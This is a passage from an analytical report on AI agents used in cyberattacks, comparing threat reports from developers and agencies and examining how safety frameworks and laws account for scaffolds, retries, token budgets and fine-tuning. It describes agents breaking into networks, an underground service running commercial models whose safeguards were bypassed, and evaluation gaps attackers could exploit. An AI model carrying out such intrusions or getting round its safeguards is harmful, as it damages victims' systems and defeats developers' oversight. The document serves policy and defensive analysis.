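- Between January and October, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns and used AI only to write tools and scripts.

A government could count all three as AI attacks in its statistics, but only the first relied on agents to carry out the work. TrendAI inferred this from the reports on the server, which had the same format for every organisation, so an automated process probably produced them. The files show that the platform tested these organisations for weaknesses, but not that it broke into them. TrendAI says that attackers now have more labour available but are still looking for easy ways in.

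Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published similar findings on 24 November in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026). The team tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into several kinds of system with standard tools. This again suggests that the danger came from the scaffold, which connected existing tools to a model, rather than from new methods of attack.

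In the same week, Switzerland confirmed its first attacks by AI agents. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the country's cybersecurity agency counted five attacks, four of them successful. Three were against operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. The agency does not know who was responsible.

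The Swiss agency says that agents switch methods when defences respond, but it is describing such agents in general and does not connect the behaviour to any of the five cases. If it is right, agents can adjust their attack against a working defence. AISI has not yet tested this ability on its ranges with a live security team. Italy's national response team reports that agents adapt within seconds, and that in cases it observed directly they broke into many systems within a few hours. Without the agents' logs, nobody can tell whether they learned from a failure or moved to the next method on a list.

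The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the most restrained assessment in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already obtain, but that AI had made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. It attributed the lower cost largely to free attack frameworks, combined with inexpensive open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

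That description fits search across many targets better than any gain in skill. An attacker who relies on known weaknesses benefits most from checking more organisations more often. On this evidence, the danger has grown most for organisations that leave known flaws unfixed. The NCSC's finding also suggests how quickly scaffolds spread. In 2025, a state-sponsored group had to work hard to build one, but by September 2026 Anthropic found that free frameworks offered much of the same design to anyone who downloaded them.

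The table rates each case on the published accounts.

| Case | Retries and search | Scaffold | Correction within a run | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Suggested | Shown | Suggested | Absent |
| Russian espionage group | Shown | Shown | Shown, when rebuilding malware | Absent |
| Chinese-speaking group with its own lab | Shown | Shown | Shown, in the lab | Absent |
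| French-speaking hacktivist | Suggested | Shown | Shown, on a test copy | Absent |
| Attacks on about thirty AI companies | Shown, across targets | Shown | Suggested | Absent |
| exploit_agent | Suggested | Shown | Absent | Absent |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | Suggested | Shown | Absent | Absent |
| Five Swiss cases | Suggested | Shown | Suggested | Absent |

Investigators have documented correction only in work that agents did on the attackers' own systems, where a mistake carries no risk. The evidence for correction in decisions inside a victim's network is at most suggestive. Every agent has a scaffold, so an entry in the scaffold column does not show that the scaffold made the agent better. Evidence of improvement is rarer and comes mainly from the Russian group's revised instructions and the Chinese-speaking group's growing store of notes.

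### What each observer can see

These reports are not a random sample of attacks. An AI developer can read the requests that attackers send to its own models, including those for attacks that fail, but it sees little of what the attackers do elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only how Claude was used, though it inferred that other leading models were probably being misused in similar ways. When an attacker uses several models, each provider sees only part of the attack. The exploit_agent system, for example, combined leading commercial models with others that ran on the attackers' own hardware.

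The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on broader evidence, combining investigations at breached companies by Google's Mandiant unit with activity involving its Gemini models and its own research. But investigators at a breached company can see what the agent did, and often can't observe the model behind it.

The apparent success rate also depends on which attacks the observer can see. The 2025 espionage group broke into a handful of roughly 30 targets, and the hacktivist into at least a third of 42. In Switzerland, four of the five attacks succeeded. Anthropic could see failed attempts, while the Swiss organisations came forward voluntarily, and a company is more likely to notice and report an attack that succeeded. The higher Swiss rate therefore doesn't show that agents had become far more effective. The number of available attack tools had nearly doubled since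 October, according to the Swiss agency, but that figure doesn't measure success either, because it counts neither attacks nor victims.

Careless and noisy attackers are easier to catch. Both Google's main case and TrendAI's three cases came from servers that the attackers had left exposed. Otto reports Google's finding that these tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, and Dekel and Fakterman also found that agents left recognisable traces. Most attacking agents today may behave this way, but investigators would reach the same conclusion if quiet agents existed and went undetected. Italy's response team warns that each of an agent's actions, taken alone, can look like normal traffic.

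This bias probably leads threat reports to overstate the role of retries and scaffolds relative to training. Repeated attempts and scans of thousands of systems create many records, and investigators can find an entire scaffold on an exposed server. An agent that succeeds on its first attempt because it was better prepared leaves much less evidence.

Commercial interests also affect the reports. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short post published with the November report, also promotes a Google security product that runs on Gemini. Unit 42's report appears on a page that lists 15 of the company's products and services. Anthropic ended its 2025 report by arguing that the abilities behind the attack also made Claude crucial for defence. A dramatic threat helps all three companies sell protection, though an AI developer also has a reason to play down misuse of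 its own models.

These interests probably influence the headlines more than the facts. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that most attackers still exploit known, unfixed problems, but faster and at greater scale. TrendAI, which also sells security products, reached a similar conclusion, as did the NCSC, a government agency that doesn't sell them. Because these observers have different interests, their agreement is better evidence than a claim that an attack was the first of its kind.

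### Why fine-tuning would leave few traces

None of these cases shows an attacker retraining a model on records of earlier attacks, but two reports describe related activity. One of them, Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*, reports that Google observed actors linked to China and North Korea using specialised collections of data on software vulnerabilities. These actors could have trained a model on the data or just given it to a model to read, and the article does not specify which.

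The other report, the February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes an underground service that was advertised as having its own AI model but actually ran on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. Sellers of such services have a reason to advertise a custom model, so an advertisement alone is not evidence of fine-tuning.

If attackers train open-weight models privately, the models' developers would have no record of it, and victims would see the commands a model runs but not its weights. Victims could mistake a retrained model that makes fewer mistakes for a newer model or a skilled person. Even the attacker's server may not show whether a model was retrained. TrendAI had logs, tools and command histories from three attack servers and still did not know which AI models the attackers had used.

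The lack of reports of attacks with retrained models is weak evidence that none have happened. If 20 groups had each attacked with a retrained model, and each had a 2% chance that someone would recognise the training and report it, the chance of no reports would be 0.98²⁰, or 67%. With a 20% chance per group, it would be about 1%. Nobody knows the true figure, but the lower one seems more realistic because investigators usually learn little about the model.

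Attackers may also have had little reason so far to train a model. They can download a framework, use a cheap open model or steal access to a leading one, and most victims in these reports had weaknesses that such agents could already exploit. Fine-tuning is therefore plausibly rare at present. This inference rests on attackers' incentives, which could change if providers cut off stolen access or defenders fix the easy weaknesses. The lack of reported cases supports it only slightly.

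## How safety frameworks and laws treat adaptation

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which specify dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards the developer will apply when a model reaches them. To decide whether a model has reached one of these levels, the developer has to estimate what an attacker could do with the model. That depends on which adaptation mechanisms the attacker can use and how much they can spend.

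### Thresholds for hacking ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

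Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model outside the company, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable and support that judgment with a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release). Google also recommends protecting the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

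In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm. The new tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might undermine human control, but it does not cover hacking. A model that only made ordinary break-ins cheaper and more frequent, as the NCSC observed in autumn 2026, could therefore do considerable damage without reaching any Google threshold.

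Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and the automation of research. The policy is about catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, was written for California's AI law and does cover cyberattacks.

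### What the frameworks assume about attackers

Google's evaluators try to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that they test the systems people are likely to build with a model. Inference compute, the computing power used to run a model, includes the token budget. Google does not define "appropriate" with a token limit, a number of attempts or a level of attacker skill, so an evaluator could give the model one short attempt per task or twenty long ones and argue that either was appropriate.

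Google recognises that outsiders may work much harder than its own evaluators to draw out a model's capabilities, and concludes that tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than Google does. The exception does not cover hacking, where a well-funded attacker may spend months on one scaffold.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is more specific. Evaluators use the model's strongest settings and the best available scaffolds, and they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do. OpenAI followed this approach in its experiment with gpt-oss.

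Du and colleagues trained a small planner that improved attacks by GPT-5.5 without changing GPT-5.5's weights. Limiting fine-tuning tests to open-weight models can miss this kind of improvement. To cover it, an evaluator would have to train a helper model and test the two models together.

Long attacks also require an agent that can work alone for a long time. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy as a research category, meaning the company was still developing threat models and tests for it. Long-range autonomy therefore had no threshold of its own in that version of the framework, though it could still affect a model's cybersecurity rating.

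The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, specified how much computing power to spend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. It also required a sixfold buffer so that tests would give a warning well before further scaling took a model past a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with a general requirement to match the effort expected of attackers. It also required a new assessment once a model had accumulated six months of improvements after its initial training, up from three. Version 3.4 instead requires a report on the risks of all released models every three to six months.

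Evaluators can miss simple methods when requirements are worded generally. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that, in the first year of its policy, some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which means making several attempts and keeping the best. The company thought it had probably not seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such omissions.

The table compares how the three developers treat each mechanism when they assess hacking. For OpenAI, it includes a 2025 public warning as well as the framework.

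| Mechanism | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning in long runs | Strongest model settings | Not mentioned for hacking | "Appropriate" inference compute, with no figure |
| Retry and search | Warning about brute-force attacks | Not mentioned for hacking | Not named, but may count as inference compute |
| Scaffold | Best available | Not mentioned for hacking | "Appropriate" scaffolding |
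| Fine-tuning | Tested if OpenAI plans to release the weights | Not mentioned for hacking; modified weights considered for novel biological weapons | Not named, but may count as an "augmentation" |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers write detailed threat scenarios that describe the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques and the likely damage. Developers could also include the attacker's budget and whether the target can be attacked again, so that evaluators know how many tokens and attempts to allow.

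### How developers apply the rules

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach a High rating in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test that August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI linked its models' progress to their growing ability to work alone for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible.

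Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, an extract from the same story, includes a remark that any defended environment would catch this "pretty easily". CTF scores cannot show whether it would.

By August 2026, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert judgement. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) notes that OpenAI had rated its earlier systems High. GPT-6 Astra later took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every run that finished.

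A company that applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability level is allowing for adaptation, because it does not first have to find the exact budget or scaffold at which the model becomes dangerous. But it still has to decide how much doubt is enough to act on, and an evaluator who makes only short attempts will have less reason to doubt that the model is below the level.

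Anthropic tests hacking extensively even though its main policy has no threshold for it. In its September 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost every hacking test in the card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the contents list of November's card for Mythos 5.2, which puts hacking in a separate chapter from the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

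Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and biology. Organisations that want to use Mythos for beneficial security work have to apply for access. Anthropic has not publicly stated a level of hacking ability at which it would have to add to these safeguards.

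Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the biology tests. Each new model scores somewhat higher than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether it has crossed a threshold, without having said beforehand what score would count as crossing it. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, but doubts the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. The same problem would arise for hacking if a new scaffold or a larger budget suddenly made a model much more capable.

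Evaluators normally assume that an attacker can get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls it standard to run hacking tests without the safeguards that ship with released models. This prevents refusals from hiding a model's skill, but it covers only one of an attacker's advantages. An evaluator can remove every safeguard and still underestimate the model by stopping the agent too early or using a poor scaffold.

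A published score is hard to compare with a threshold if the developer does not also publish the limits on each attempt. In March 2026 AISI found that some organisations reported their limits on tokens, turns, time and spending, but not consistently.

### How a token limit can decide the result

The token limit used in a test can determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If a framework required stronger safeguards at a 20% success rate, this model would be well below the threshold at the lower limit and well above it at the higher one. Real frameworks do not define their cyber thresholds this way, but developers have to compare test results with some standard.

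If AISI's logarithmic trend holds between the two points, the success rate with a budget of T million tokens is

success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4 percentage points × log₂(T / 2).

The model then reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens. In a test limited to 10 million tokens, five times the original budget, it would still reach only about 17.5%, below the threshold.

Retries could also take the model over the threshold. If it has a 5% chance of solving each task in one attempt, five independent attempts of up to 2 million tokens each succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Together they use at most 10 million tokens. But retries would add nothing if the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so the developer would need results for individual tasks to tell which is the case.

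If someone publishes a better scaffold after the model's release, and it adds 5 points at every token budget, the model would reach 20% at about 7 million tokens instead of 14 million. A developer that had tested the old scaffold with 10 million tokens would have rated the model below the threshold, but the model would exceed the threshold for an attacker using the new scaffold with the same budget.

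A safety margin could help. Google sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to give a warning before a model reaches the actual threshold. In this example, the model would trigger an alert set at 5% even in the 2-million-token test. But the short test cannot distinguish this model from one that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and only 6% at 50 million, so a margin wide enough to cover the first would produce a false alarm for the second.

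No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, one of its cyber ranges, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks, even for models that could finish with more tokens. AISI therefore recommends treating a score as a lower bound if the success rate is still rising when the test ends.

### Improvements after release

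Google also reassesses a released model when a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, if the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This covers fine-tuning by Google. A better scaffold built by someone else does not create a new version of the model, so it would not by itself trigger this check. Google could still respond, because it monitors how people use its models and may widen its safety buffer if progress is faster than expected. Its assessment of remaining risk can also account for later capability improvements.

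GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Some companies now write separate documents for these laws. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

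The EU Code comes closest to naming all four mechanisms. Signatories agree to match the methods that realistic attackers could use to get the most out of a model. The Code's examples of what evaluators can adjust include inference compute, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. Signatories also agree to keep a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment. The Code doesn't set a number of tokens or attempts, so evaluators have to decide what a realistic attacker would do.

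California's SB 53 deals mainly with changes that developers make themselves. A developer must publish information about a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, by the time it deploys the model. To determine whether a model is large enough for the law to apply, the developer must count the computing power it used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training. An attacker who privately retrains an open-weight model is outside this process, so the original developer's assessment would have to anticipate the retraining. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

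### The case against assuming the worst

Cost is one reason for developers not to test every possible improvement, although running the model is often a small part of that cost. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost $10 on average, so five attempts at each of its 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 per model. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run.

Newer models can cost much more. Claude Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so an attempt that uses 50 million would cost $400 at the full price, and 355 such attempts would cost $142,000. The actual cost would probably be much lower, because providers usually charge less for text that a model rereads and many attempts end early. A leading developer could afford even $142,000, but that covers only one scaffold and one version of the model.

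Five scaffolds and three versions of a model, including fine-tuned ones, already make 15 combinations, and testing them all would take about $53,000 at AISI's average cost. Testing different token limits need not multiply that cost, because one long run also shows whether the agent would have succeeded within any shorter limit. Building the tests can cost more than running them, as with Zero Energy, which took five months of work.

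A more basic objection is that no test can rule out every future improvement. In AISI's example, the success rate would reach 100% at about 410 billion tokens if the trend continued that far. It almost certainly would not, but the calculation shows that a rule with no limit on the attacker's resources could place nearly any model above a threshold. The threshold would then no longer separate weak models from strong ones, and developers would have to apply their strongest safeguards to both.

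Anthropic found precise rules hard to follow. It dropped the sixfold buffer partly because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. Its fixed testing methods became outdated as research advanced, and assessments every three months left staff less time to improve the tests. These are good reasons to revise the numbers often but weaker reasons to omit them from published results. Readers need the token limit and the number of attempts to judge whether a test matched an attacker's likely efforts.

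Safeguards also have drawbacks. Google's framework calls for measures in proportion to the risk, and takes into account whether other companies already offer similar abilities with weaker protection. If they do, holding back one more model may achieve little. But this comparison depends on how the models are tested. Two models could look equally dangerous in a short test even if one would become far more capable with a larger budget.

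AISI is working on ways to find a sensible budget limit with less computation. One is to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as its budget increases. Another is to forecast the results of long runs from shorter ones. Both could make high-budget testing more practical, but they apply only to the agent as it is on the day of the test. Estimating the effect of a new scaffold or further training requires a separate test, which is part of the dynamic risk assessment that Wei and colleagues call for.
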